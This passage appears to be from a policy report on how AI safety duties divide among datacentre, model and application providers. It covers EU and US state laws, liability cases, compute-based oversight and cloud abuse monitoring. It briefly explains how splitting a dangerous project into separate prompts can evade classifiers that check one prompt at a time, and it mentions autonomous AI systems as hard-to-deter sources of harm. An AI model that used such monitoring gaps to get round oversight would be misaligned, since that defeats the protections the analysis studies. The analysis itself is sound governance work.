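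Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first US law to require annual independent audits of large developers. Incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The penalties match New York's, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows.

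Congress could override much of this. SB 53 states that it gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it, and Wiley notes that the Trump administration would prefer one federal law to a patchwork of state ones.

### High-risk applications in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk applications. Some of these applications are on a list of sensitive uses, which includes screening job applicants and setting health insurance prices. Others are safety components of products that already need approval, such as medical devices.

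The rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, describes what the company that provides a high-risk application will have to do. It must:

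- look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, and reduce them
- use training and test data that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible
- design the system so that people can oversee it
- make it record events automatically, and keep the logs it controls
- achieve suitable accuracy, reliability and cybersecurity
- monitor the system after selling it, and report serious incidents

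An organisation that uses the system, such as an employer, has lighter duties under Article 26 of the Act. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, watch for problems and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system without building one from scratch. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants takes on all the duties of a high-risk system's provider. The chatbot's original provider must then hand over documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

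| Law | Who must comply | Applies from | First incident report due | Maximum penalty | Datacentre provider's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | None | 3% of turnover or €15 million | None |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of systemic-risk models | 2 August 2025 | Without undue delay | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Only through the model provider's contract |
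| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers; audits only above $500 million revenue | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
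| AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and users of high-risk applications | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Usually 15 days | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Possibly a supplier under Article 25(4) |

### Does Article 25(4) cover rented computing?

The provider of a high-risk application may need information that only its suppliers have. For example, its own software may record every decision, while the underlying model's logs are on a cloud company's machines. Article 25(4) therefore requires a written agreement between the application provider and any third party that supplies "an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components, or processes" for the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the application provider needs to comply. Free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models.

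Read literally, this covers a GPU cloud, because renting out chips is a service and the application uses it. Recital 88, which explains the article, supports arguments for and against this reading. It refers to inputs that the provider has "incorporated" into the AI system, a word that suits software better than a server. But it also mentions model training as one purpose of such inputs, and many customers rent chips for training.

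Schnurr argues for a narrow reading, in which a supplier has duties only if it contracts directly with the application provider about that particular system. If a GPU cloud rents chips to a model provider, and a hiring company then builds on the model, the GPU cloud would have no duties to the hiring company. If the hiring company rented the chips itself and told the GPU cloud what they were for, Article 25(4) could apply. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms of service, unless they had knowingly accepted such a use. Microsoft, which rents out computing power and would benefit from a narrow reading, supported the series in which the paper appeared.

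Even if the article covers rented chips, the help it requires would probably be modest. Schnurr suggests that the more an input affects a system's risks, the more information the application provider should be able to request. Chips have very little effect on which applicants a hiring tool prefers. The hiring company could reasonably ask its GPU cloud for relevant logs, a description of its security, and prompt warning of break-ins and faults, but not for an explanation of why the tool rejected someone.

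### When AI runs the datacentre

A datacentre provider can have duties under the high-risk rules in its own right if it uses AI to keep its building safe. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, which includes datacentres and cloud services. Recital 55 gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

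A datacentre provider that buys such a system will have the duties of a user from December 2027, so it will need trained staff who can step in when the system is wrong. A datacentre provider that develops its own system will also have the duties of a provider. Software that only adjusts the cooling to save electricity is probably not a safety component, and neither is a tool used purely for cybersecurity. These duties protect the people and equipment in the building and do not cover the models that tenants run there.

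### Which layer can carry out which measure

Legal writing on the AI Act tends to leave out datacentre providers. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) divides the duties among model providers, companies that fine-tune models, companies that build them into products, and users. The table below adds the datacentre provider and shows what each layer can do, regardless of what the law requires. Here, a datacentre provider is a company that rents out space or machines and does not run the model itself.

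| Measure | Datacentre provider | Model provider | Application provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Can help, by hosting private tests on protected hardware | Can do: it has the model with and without its safeguards | Can help, by testing its own product |
| Refusal training | Cannot do: it has no control over the weights | Can do: it sets the weights | Can help, if the model provider allows fine-tuning |
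| Prompt filters | Cannot do: it does not normally see prompts | Can do, on its own service | Can do: it knows what the product is for |
| Age checks | Cannot do: it has no contact with users | Can help, by offering safer settings for children | Can do: it manages users' accounts |
| Human oversight of decisions | Cannot do: it does not see the decisions | Can help, by explaining when the model is unreliable | Can do, by requiring a person's approval |
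| Incident reports | Can help, by reporting break-ins and supplying logs | Can do, for faults in the model | Can do: it often receives the first complaints |
| Weight security | Can do its share: building, staff and network | Can do its share: keys and employees' access | Cannot do, unless it holds a copy |
| Customer checks | Can do, for companies that rent computing | Can do, for companies that buy access to the model | Can do, for users of the product |
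| Training-run reports | Can help, by checking the claimed size against its bills | Can do: it knows the purpose and the total | Cannot do: it did not train the model |
| Shutdown | Can do, for machines or a whole customer | Can do, for one model or account it controls | Can do, for its own product |

A datacentre provider can carry out only three of the ten measures itself, and it shares weight security with its customer. It can do nothing useful about refusal training, prompt filters, age checks or human oversight, because these depend on the content of the model's work or on contact with its users. These limits matter more for some harms than for others.

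### Weapons advice from a chatbot

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that helps students with their homework. A user asks it how to make a nerve agent and gets usable instructions.

The model provider had the best chance to prevent this. Before releasing the model, it could have tested how much the model knew about chemical weapons, trained it to refuse such requests, and put a filter on its service to catch any the model failed to refuse. Article 55 requires providers of the largest models to test for and reduce this kind of risk, and the three state laws require large developers to explain how they manage it.

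The application provider could have added a filter suited to its product. A homework chatbot never needs to explain how to produce a nerve agent, so a filter could block those instructions. It would still make mistakes, because the chatbot does need to explain how nerve agents affect the body. The provider could also close the user's account. An age check would not help, since an adult with the instructions is at least as dangerous as a child.

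The GPU cloud could have done almost nothing. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), so a 1,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion weights takes about 2 × 10^14 operations. One H100 running at 400 trillion operations a second does that in half a second. The GPU cloud would have had to detect that half-second of work among all the harmless answers its chips produced that day, without being able to read any of them.

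The developer might not have to report the answer in California either. SB 53 treats this kind of misuse as a critical safety incident only once a catastrophic risk has led to harm. If the user never made the weapon, the public might not learn of the failure unless the company chose to disclose it.

### A biased hiring tool

An employer in Spain ranks job applicants with a tool built on a general-purpose model. The tool shortlists 100 of 500 men (20%) but only 60 of 500 equally qualified women (12%), so a woman's chance of being shortlisted is three-fifths of a man's.

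Someone has to compare the tool's results for men and women to find this bias, because it can't be seen in a single decision. The comparison requires the applicants' sex, their qualifications and the tool's rankings. The employer has all of these, and the application provider may have them too. From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will require the application provider to look for this bias before selling the tool and to monitor its performance afterwards. The Act will also require the employer to assign someone competent to oversee the tool. Both must already obey ordinary equality law.

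The model provider can describe known biases in its documentation and correct them in later versions. But it may not know how the tool turns the model's output into a ranking, and the bias may come from that step.

The tool does the same amount of computing whether its rankings are fair or not, so the datacentre provider's records would be the same in either case. Under Article 25(4), the application provider might be entitled to the datacentre provider's logs, but these would help more with investigating a crash or a break-in than with explaining the shortlist. The US frontier laws do not cover this harm because it involves no deaths and far less than $1 billion in damage.

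### An undeclared training run

A developer that rented 65,000 H100s for 90 days and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, without telling any government, would break the law if it intended to sell the model in the EU. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will pass 10^25 operations.

A developer that trains a model in the United States without telling anyone may have broken no law. California's SB 53 does not require developers to announce training runs, and it requires a public report only when a developer releases a model to others. A large developer must still have a framework and submit summaries of the risks from internal use. But a well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model for its own use and have almost nothing to file unless there was a critical safety incident.

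The model provider knows what it trained, but in this case it is the company hiding the run. An application provider knows nothing about a model that nobody has released. The datacentre provider is therefore the only independent source of evidence among the three. Its bills would show that a customer had used enough chips to pass 10^26 operations, and it could ask what they were for. None of the laws in this section requires it to ask or to tell anyone the answer. The US reporting proposal of 2024 would not have added such a duty, because cluster owners would have reported only their own machines. If the developer had used its own datacentres, there would be no outside source of evidence.

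### Stolen weights on rented chips

A thief who copied the one-terabyte weights of a leading model could set up a shell company and rent two servers with eight H100s each. Within hours, the thief could be selling access to the model with its refusals removed.

The model provider no longer controls the stolen copy. It could send datacentre providers a digital fingerprint of the file, but the thief could change the fingerprint by changing a single weight, and datacentre providers normally can't search customers' files on rented machines. The thief is also the application provider, so no honest company can add filters or check users.

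The reporting rules leave gaps too. California and New York treat the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers use a wider definition that includes damage to property, but this does not widen the developer's own duty to report. A model provider that has signed the EU code of practice must report the theft to the AI Office within five days. If the thief broke into a European datacentre provider's own systems, that provider must normally alert the national authorities within 24 hours. None of these rules requires anyone to warn the GPU cloud where the thief is now a customer.

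That GPU cloud is nevertheless the only company in the three layers that can stop this copy. It probably won't discover the theft itself, because 16 chips are an ordinary order and the shell company's papers may be genuine. But if the police trace the thief's website to one of the GPU cloud's internet addresses, the company can identify the customer from its records and isolate both servers within minutes. The thief can load another copy of the file onto machines rented elsewhere, so the payment details and login addresses may help the police more than the shutdown.

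## Why the duties differ, and the case for heavier infrastructure duties

AI laws place few duties on datacentre providers, even where only they could stop a stolen model from running. Defenders of this arrangement say that a datacentre provider knows too little about its customers' work and that its controls harm too many bystanders. They add that closer inspection would breach customers' confidentiality, and that other companies can prevent most harms more cheaply.

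### What the provider doesn't know

It is usually unfair to blame a company for harm it could not have foreseen. For example, a GPU cloud provider that can't see a chatbot's replies can't reasonably be held responsible for the chatbot's bad medical advice.

The argument is much weaker against duties that depend on facts the provider has or could easily get, such as who the customer is and how many chips it rents. A provider can also choose to stay ignorant, for example by never asking who owns a customer, and a law that excuses this rewards it for not asking. The US export rule of November 2026 counters this by presuming the worst if a datacentre will not answer. Such a presumption would make less sense for a provider that cannot read a customer's files because the customer has encrypted them.

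### Blunt controls

Curl and Rozenshtein argue that rules become blunter the further they are from the final use of a system. In their view, upstream rules suit harms that anyone can recognise without knowing the context. Child sexual abuse material is harmful wherever it appears, but a detailed discussion of virology could help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon, and the company that runs the application is better able to tell which. Curl and Rozenshtein concede that few harms are entirely independent of context, so upstream rules rarely fit perfectly.

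A company can also target its controls more precisely when it knows more about its customers. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* With better records, it might have cut off only the people the order covered.

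A datacentre provider that knows which accounts belong to a suspect company can isolate the machines those accounts use and leave the rest running. Record keeping therefore makes any later shutdown more precise, so the imprecision of shutdowns is a poor reason to oppose it.

### Confidentiality and trade secrets

Curl and Rozenshtein warn that detailed tracking of activity on a provider's servers could expose trade secrets, such as training techniques, even if the provider keeps its promise not to read customers' work. If a rival learned when a developer moved from 10,000 chips to 40,000, how long the run lasted and how often it restarted, it could guess a good deal about the developer's next model.

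This is a strong argument against routine inspection of customers' files. Such inspection would also be hard to reconcile with confidential computing, which helps protect model weights from theft. But a law could require a provider to disclose figures it already has from billing, and the main difficulty is deciding who should receive them. The law could have the provider report only that a named customer had passed a threshold, and require the regulator to keep this secret. Identity checks would still raise the privacy objections that the Cato Institute makes.

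### The least-cost avoider

A principle of tort law, the law of compensation for harm, assigns liability to the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively.

Suppose a medical chatbot causes 100 injuries a year by recommending wrong doses, at an average cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $1 million. The service is otherwise worth $5 million a year to its users. The companies involved could respond as follows (all the figures are invented):

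| Measure | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application provider checks every dose against a drug database | $100,000 | $800,000 | $700,000 |
| Model provider trains the model to be more careful about doses | $300,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| Datacentre provider shuts down the service | $5 million in lost value | $1 million | A loss of $4 million |

The application provider is the least-cost avoider. This changes if a gang rents machines, installs an open-weight model and uses it to defraud people of $1 million a year. The gang is then the application provider and will not restrain itself, and the model provider has no control over the gang's copy of the model. If the datacentre provider could prevent half the fraud by spending $20,000 on identity checks and on responding quickly to the police, the net benefit would be $480,000.

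However, the provider does not know in advance which customer is the gang. Checking 1,000 customers at $500 each would cost $500,000, as much as the fraud the checks prevent. The principle therefore supports cheap checks on everyone, or expensive checks on a few large customers, more readily than expensive checks on everyone.

The principle can also mislead by suggesting that only one party should act. If 100 similar chatbots use the same model, the model provider's extra training prevents $60 million of harm for the same $300,000. Each chatbot still causes $400,000 of harm, and a database check that catches 80% of that would prevent another $320,000 for $100,000, so both measures are worth taking. Having more chatbots doesn't make action by the datacentre provider more cost-effective, because it would still have to shut them down.

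Curl and Rozenshtein accept that people will often disagree about who the least-cost avoider is. As a starting point, they suggest looking to developers and deployers for unpredictable failures, such as invented facts, and to users for deliberate misuse. For material that is harmful in any context, they say joint and several liability across the production chain may be appropriate. A victim could then recover the whole loss from any liable company in the chain. If the chain included datacentre providers, large cloud companies would be obvious targets for lawsuits, even if they had contributed little to the harm.

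### Hosts under the EU Digital Services Act

Lawmakers faced a similar problem when websites began to store other people's words and pictures. The EU now addresses it through the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. Under the Act, a host, meaning a company that stores information for customers, is not liable for illegal material if it doesn't actually know about the material and quickly removes it or blocks access once it finds out. A host is treated as knowing about the material if it receives a complaint precise enough for a careful host to see that the material is illegal without detailed legal analysis.

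The Act also forbids imposing a general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store or search for signs of illegal activity. Courts and regulators can still order a host to remove particular material or identify a particular customer. A host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities.

The Act's introduction gives cloud computing as an example of hosting, so these rules probably cover a GPU cloud that stores customers' files. A colocation landlord, which supplies a room and electricity, fits the definition of hosting less well. The AI Act expressly leaves the liability rules for hosts in place.

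Liability after notice works well for a web page, because the complainant can give its address and the host can open it. It would also work for a fraudulent website running on rented machines, but it suits a dangerous training run much less well. A GPU cloud provider that is told a customer is training a model to design toxins has nothing comparable to open and judge, and the training may not be illegal.

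The EU's ban on general monitoring would probably prevent a member state from making GPU clouds search every customer's jobs for illegal training. A duty to count chip-hours looks easier to defend, because the provider would not have to examine stored information or look for crimes. Courts have had little reason to consider this distinction, since disputes about hosting have mostly concerned posts, files and web pages. The EU could create an exception to the ban in a later law.

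A host might avoid looking for abuse because it fears learning something that would make it liable. The Act reduces this fear by stating that a host does not lose its protection merely because it investigates voluntarily and in good faith. But if the host finds something illegal, it must act on it.

### Twitter v. Taamneh

The US Supreme Court has been even more reluctant to hold service providers responsible for what their customers do. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack that killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an antiterrorism law that covers anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. They argued that the companies had known for years that Islamic State used their services to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to stop it.

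The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and the companies had treated Islamic State much like any other user. The Court compared them with telephone and email companies, which are not normally to blame for crimes their customers plan. It also found that the relatives had identified no duty requiring the companies to cut off customers who used their services for illegal ends.

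A GPU cloud that rents machines to thousands of customers on standard terms could make the same argument, but one that assigned engineers to a customer's cluster for months would find it harder to call itself a passive supplier. The Court also left room for liability when a company provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells especially dangerous goods. It cited a 1940s case in which a drug company sent a doctor far more morphine than a normal practice would need. By analogy, a very large order of chips from a customer with no plausible use for them might count against a provider that had other reasons to suspect a crime.

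### Cox v. Sony

In March 2026 the Court took a similar approach to copyright. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music copyright owners sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement at subscribers' internet addresses. According to the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, Sony complained that Cox had disconnected only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the copyright owners $1 billion.

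All nine justices ruled for Cox. Seven held that a provider is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended the customer to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it, with no significant lawful use. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) concludes that the majority seemingly rejected an older test, under which a provider could be liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

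Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but thought the majority should have left room for other grounds of liability, such as aiding and abetting. She also accused the majority of upending the incentives Congress created in 1998, when it offered legal protection to internet providers that disconnect repeat infringers in appropriate cases. A provider that is not liable anyway has little reason to meet the conditions for that protection.

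Because rented AI chips have many lawful uses, the majority's reasoning would probably protect a GPU cloud whose customer trained a model on pirated books, even if the provider had received complaints. It probably wouldn't protect a provider that had advertised its machines as a safe place for piracy. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* also identifies possible implications for generative AI services.

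*Cox* is a copyright case, and courts need not apply it to fraud or injury. The facts also differ. Cox, the internet provider, could not tell which of a coffee shop's customers had downloaded a song, whereas a GPU cloud deals with a named company that may spend millions of dollars.

Neither Supreme Court decision protects a provider from liability for its own carelessness. If a thief walks through an unlocked door and copies a model's weights, the model provider can sue the datacentre provider for failing to guard the building. The decisions also do not stop legislatures from creating new duties. They help explain why American datacentre providers have few duties to police their customers today, but they have little bearing on whether Congress should add more.

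### The case for heavier duties

One argument for heavier duties is that a few companies provide most of the infrastructure. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold two-thirds of a $600 billion cloud market, according to Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing*. That figure covers ordinary cloud services as well as AI, and GPU clouds have become important suppliers of AI chips, but a regulator would still have far fewer companies to watch than if it supervised every application. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that the largest cloud companies are headquartered in the United States, which makes them easier for American authorities to reach.

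Large datacentres are hard to hide. They need a lot of electricity, and some are visible in satellite images. A chip can perform only a limited number of operations per second, so a provider can measure its use and deny it to a particular customer. By contrast, anyone who has a model's weights can copy them and carry them on a disk.

These advantages matter most when the courts cannot reach the source of the harm. Curl and Rozenshtein mention foreign adversaries, anonymous criminals and autonomous AI systems. The threat of a fine does not deter a fraudster nobody can identify or a piece of software. A datacentre provider, by contrast, has an address and assets, and can withdraw a customer's access at once.

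Honest customers need checking too, because most AI safety law relies on what developers say about themselves. A developer that trains a model secretly is penalised only if somebody finds out. Suppose the maximum fine is $1 million, as in California, and the chance of detection is 10%. The expected penalty is then $100,000, or 0.1% of the cost of a $100 million training run. If checks against datacentre records raised the chance to 90%, the expected penalty would rise to $900,000. That is still small, but an investigation could also drive away customers and investors. Curl and Rozenshtein cite research showing that the certainty of punishment deters crime far more than its severity, and suggest that governments may gain more from better monitoring than from larger fines.

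The case weakens when a harmful job needs only a few chips, however visible the building may be.

### Banks as a model

The law can impose duties on a company that did not cause a crime and cannot be sure one has taken place, as it does with banks. US banks must identify customers, keep records, report suspicious transactions and freeze accounts when the law requires. They do not need proof that a customer is a criminal to report a suspicion, and federal law protects them from lawsuits over such reports. The reporting laws also override the confidentiality that banks owe their customers.

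This answers the claim that a company should have no duties unless it knows what its customers are doing. It also partly answers the confidentiality objection, since a law can specify what a company must disclose and to whom. Curl and Rozenshtein compare the power to cut off cloud access with a bank's power to freeze an account. They think this power makes cloud rules more like financial regulation than trade regulation.

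The comparison with banks supports duties to identify customers and keep records better than it supports a duty to report suspicious activity. A datacentre provider can do the first two about as well as a bank can, but chip-hours are much weaker evidence of a crime than payments are. A vague duty to report "suspicious computing" would therefore produce many useless reports, while a duty to report customers above a fixed size would at least be clear.

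Banks that fear penalties sometimes close the accounts of whole groups of customers, such as charities working in war zones, because checking them costs more than their business is worth. Datacentre providers might do the same to foreign researchers or new companies with complicated ownership. A law could reduce this risk by punishing providers only for failing to make the required checks properly, and not for accepting a criminal who passes them.

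### Cloud companies as regulators of their rivals

The largest cloud companies compete with the businesses they check, which banks seldom do. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator says they supply, buy from, compete with and invest in the companies that use their clouds. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell access to their own models while renting machines to other model providers.

A duty to ask customers about large training runs would give a cloud company a legal reason to request its rivals' plans. A power to suspend suspicious customers would let it delay a competitor's model and call the delay a safety measure. This conflict of interest could also make the cloud company too lenient. According to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, OpenAI and Anthropic each have a large technology company among their biggest investors. An investor would be reluctant to report a company it partly owns.

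It cites a US Federal Trade Commission finding that large cloud companies prioritised firms they had invested in over smaller start-ups when allocating scarce chips. Providers could use safety duties as a respectable excuse for this favouritism, although the duties would not create it.

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator proposes know-your-customer checks and rules that treat cloud computing more like a public utility. Structural separation would stop one company from running both the cloud and businesses that compete with its cloud customers. Neutrality rules would require cloud companies to treat customers alike. A less drastic safeguard would be to send information about large customers straight to a regulator and bar the cloud company's own model developers from seeing it.

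Governments could also misuse these powers. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that officials with broad authority to cut off computing might target companies the governing party dislikes, or use the threat to win concessions unrelated to safety. Court review of any long suspension would make this harder.

### Moving abroad

Strict rules may drive customers to providers in other countries. Curl and Rozenshtein expect the problem to grow, because governments that want independence from American oversight can build their own clouds. Controls that are more effective at first also create a stronger reason to avoid them.

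Moving can be difficult, however. Customers often pay to take their data out of a large cloud, and they may have built their software around its tools. A developer that needs 30,000 advanced chips also has few places to go, and many of those chips will be subject to US export rules wherever they are. A customer that needs only 16 chips can move much more easily.

Light duties, such as checking identity and keeping records, give an honest company little reason to leave, while a duty to reveal training methods would give it a much stronger one. Common rules among the countries with the most AI chips would also reduce the incentive to leave.

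### Right-to-compute laws

Some American politicians want to protect the use of computers from regulation. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which became law in April 2025, allows the government to restrict privately owning computing resources or using them for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Legislators in other states have introduced similar bills.

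A Montana rule that capped the size of training runs would have to meet this test. Preventing mass deaths is surely a compelling interest, but the state would also have to show that a narrower rule would not work. An identity check might meet the test more easily, because customers who pass the check can continue their work. A court order to stop a fraud would not have to meet the test, since the Act protects only lawful uses.

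The Act does not bind the federal government, and Montana's legislature can amend it or make exceptions. It also does not prevent a datacentre provider from enforcing its own contract terms. A state could require strong security in the datacentres it rents for its own work without restricting anybody else's computing. Curl and Rozenshtein list government purchasing among the alternatives to regulation.

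### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

A safety duty on one company may lead another to put less effort into safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this with a mathematical model of two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model with some level of safety, and an application company adapts it and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

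In the simplest version, the product's revenue equals its final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so the first improvements are cheap and later ones increasingly expensive. If the companies split the revenue equally, their formulas give these results:

| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Application company adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Application company's profit |
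|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 from the application company only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| 0.50 from the developer and 1.00 in the final product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, because further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Now suppose a regulator requires the application company's product to have a safety level of at least 0.49. The developer knows the application company must reach 0.49 regardless, so it adds nothing. The application company spends 0.49², or 0.2401, to earn 0.245. It makes almost no profit but still prefers that to leaving the market. The final product is slightly less safe than without the rule.

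With an equal split, any minimum above 0.375 and below 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum, so the loss can be larger. A requirement of 0.38 would reduce safety by nearly a quarter. In the paper's worked example, the companies also renegotiate the split once they know the rule. The developer then gets about 88% of the revenue and the application company only breaks even, but safety is still 0.49.

A minimum above 0.5 cannot backfire in this way, because a company that sells the product must exceed the unregulated level. A weak rule demands less than the companies would have done anyway. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, some weak rule on the application company backfires whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue. They also find the effect in simulations where companies choose how much to invest in both safety and performance.

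Requirements on both companies can make everyone better off. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both companies' profits rise by a third. Promises alone could not have achieved this, because once the developer had done its part, the application company would have saved money by doing less. With requirements in place, each company can trust the other to do its part.

In the Fast Company Middle East article, one of the researchers compares the problem to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers might relax their own checks because they know the restaurants will inspect everything. According to the article, the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

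### Applying the model to datacentres

The model has only two layers, neither of which is a datacentre provider, so applying it to datacentres is an inference. Some of its assumptions also fit datacentres poorly. It assumes that the two companies share the revenue from each product, whereas a GPU cloud usually charges its customers for chips and time. It also adds the two companies' efforts together, so that one can make up for what the other leaves out.

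The security of model weights works differently, because an attacker can choose the least protected copy. A law that binds only the model provider could leave a serious gap unless that provider's contract with the datacentre provider fills it. This is a better argument for giving both companies security duties than the numbers in the model.

The inference is weaker for harmful answers and biased decisions, because a datacentre provider that can do almost nothing about them has no useful work to abandon.

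In the model, buyers pay for safety, but few customers will pay a GPU cloud extra for customer checks, such as questions about who owns them. A provider that asks more questions than its competitors may lose business. A common rule would remove that disadvantage by making every provider ask the same questions, at least within the countries that enforce it.

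## When one company runs several layers, or no model provider is present

Requiring every datacentre provider to question its customers achieves little when the provider and the customer are the same company. The requirement is also weaker when the provider owns part of the customer, or when the customer needs only one machine.

### Developers that own their datacentres

xAI trains its Grok models at its own Colossus site in Memphis. Google trains Gemini on its own machines and rents others out. Meta does most of its computing in-house, although it also rents from CoreWeave. CoreWeave can count the chips that Meta rents from it, but nobody outside Meta has comparable records for the rest.

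Heim and colleagues want companies like these to count as datacentre providers. A developer could then not avoid the rules by calling its computing internal or leaving itself off its customer list. However, the company would still keep records on itself and report its own violations.

For some duties, it matters little whether a developer runs its own datacentres. The developer has strong commercial reasons to protect its own weights, and it does not need to check its own identity. But someone independent has to confirm the size of its training runs, and someone must be able to stop its machines if it refuses to.

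Electricity bills can show how much computing a site can do. If a server with eight H100s draws 10 kilowatts, a site that supplies 100 megawatts to such servers has about 80,000 chips. At 400 trillion operations a second each, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in 36 days. A regulator would know from the bills that the site was large enough for such a run, but not whether one had taken place. Chip sales records would help too, but the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all design their own chips. For those chips, the regulator would have to ask the manufacturer.

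To learn more, an auditor needs access to the company's records. The auditor could pick several weeks at random, ask what each cluster was doing, and compare the answers with the job-scheduling logs and electricity readings. The company could falsify its own logs, so the regulator or the grid operator should control the electricity meter. A dishonest operator could still hide a lot of work from a power meter alone, and secure counters inside chips are years away, so much would depend on the auditor's skill. These checks would fit well into Illinois's annual audits of large developers, which begin in 2028, if the auditors examined computing records as well as safety documents.

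Shutdown is harder when the developer runs its own datacentre. A regulator can order the developer to stop, but if the developer refuses, there is no separate GPU cloud provider to turn to. Cutting the site's grid connection might not work if the site has its own generators, and if it did work, it would stop everything there.

### Clouds that run other companies' models

In a managed model service, the cloud company and the model provider are separate, but the cloud company takes over some of the model provider's work. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS copies the model provider's software into accounts that AWS owns and operates. According to AWS, the model provider has no access to those accounts, so it cannot see the logs, prompts or replies. A customer who buys directly from OpenAI instead sends prompts to the company that trained the model, and OpenAI by default keeps records for up to 30 days to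 look for abuse.

In June 2026, AWS still used only software to monitor Bedrock for abuse and did not store prompts or replies for this purpose. By November, AWS had different rules for some of the most capable models. Google Cloud described a similar two-tier system in August.

| | Amazon Bedrock, November 2026 | Google Cloud, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What software scans | Prompts and replies, including images for child sexual abuse material | Prompts, and replies too for the most capable models |
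| What the company stores for other models | Flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models, for up to 30 days | Suspicious prompts, for up to 90 days |
| What it stores for Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models | All traffic, for up to 30 days | All prompts and replies, for up to 30 days |
| Who may read it | AWS staff, if software flags Fable traffic or apparent child abuse material | Authorised Google staff, if software flags it |
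| Who can opt out | Eligible customers, on request for OpenAI's models and until 31 December 2026 for Fable | Customers with a master agreement are exempt from ordinary logging and others can apply; for the most capable models there may be no opt-out |

Storing records matters because a dangerous project can look harmless when each question is checked separately. Someone might ask about a chemical on Monday, equipment on Wednesday and ventilation on Friday. A classifier that checks one prompt at a time may flag none of them, but a search through a month of records could show the connection.

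Microsoft lets approved customers switch off storage and human review for models that it sells directly, though software may still check prompts as they arrive. If the software finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access or ask it to accept human review.

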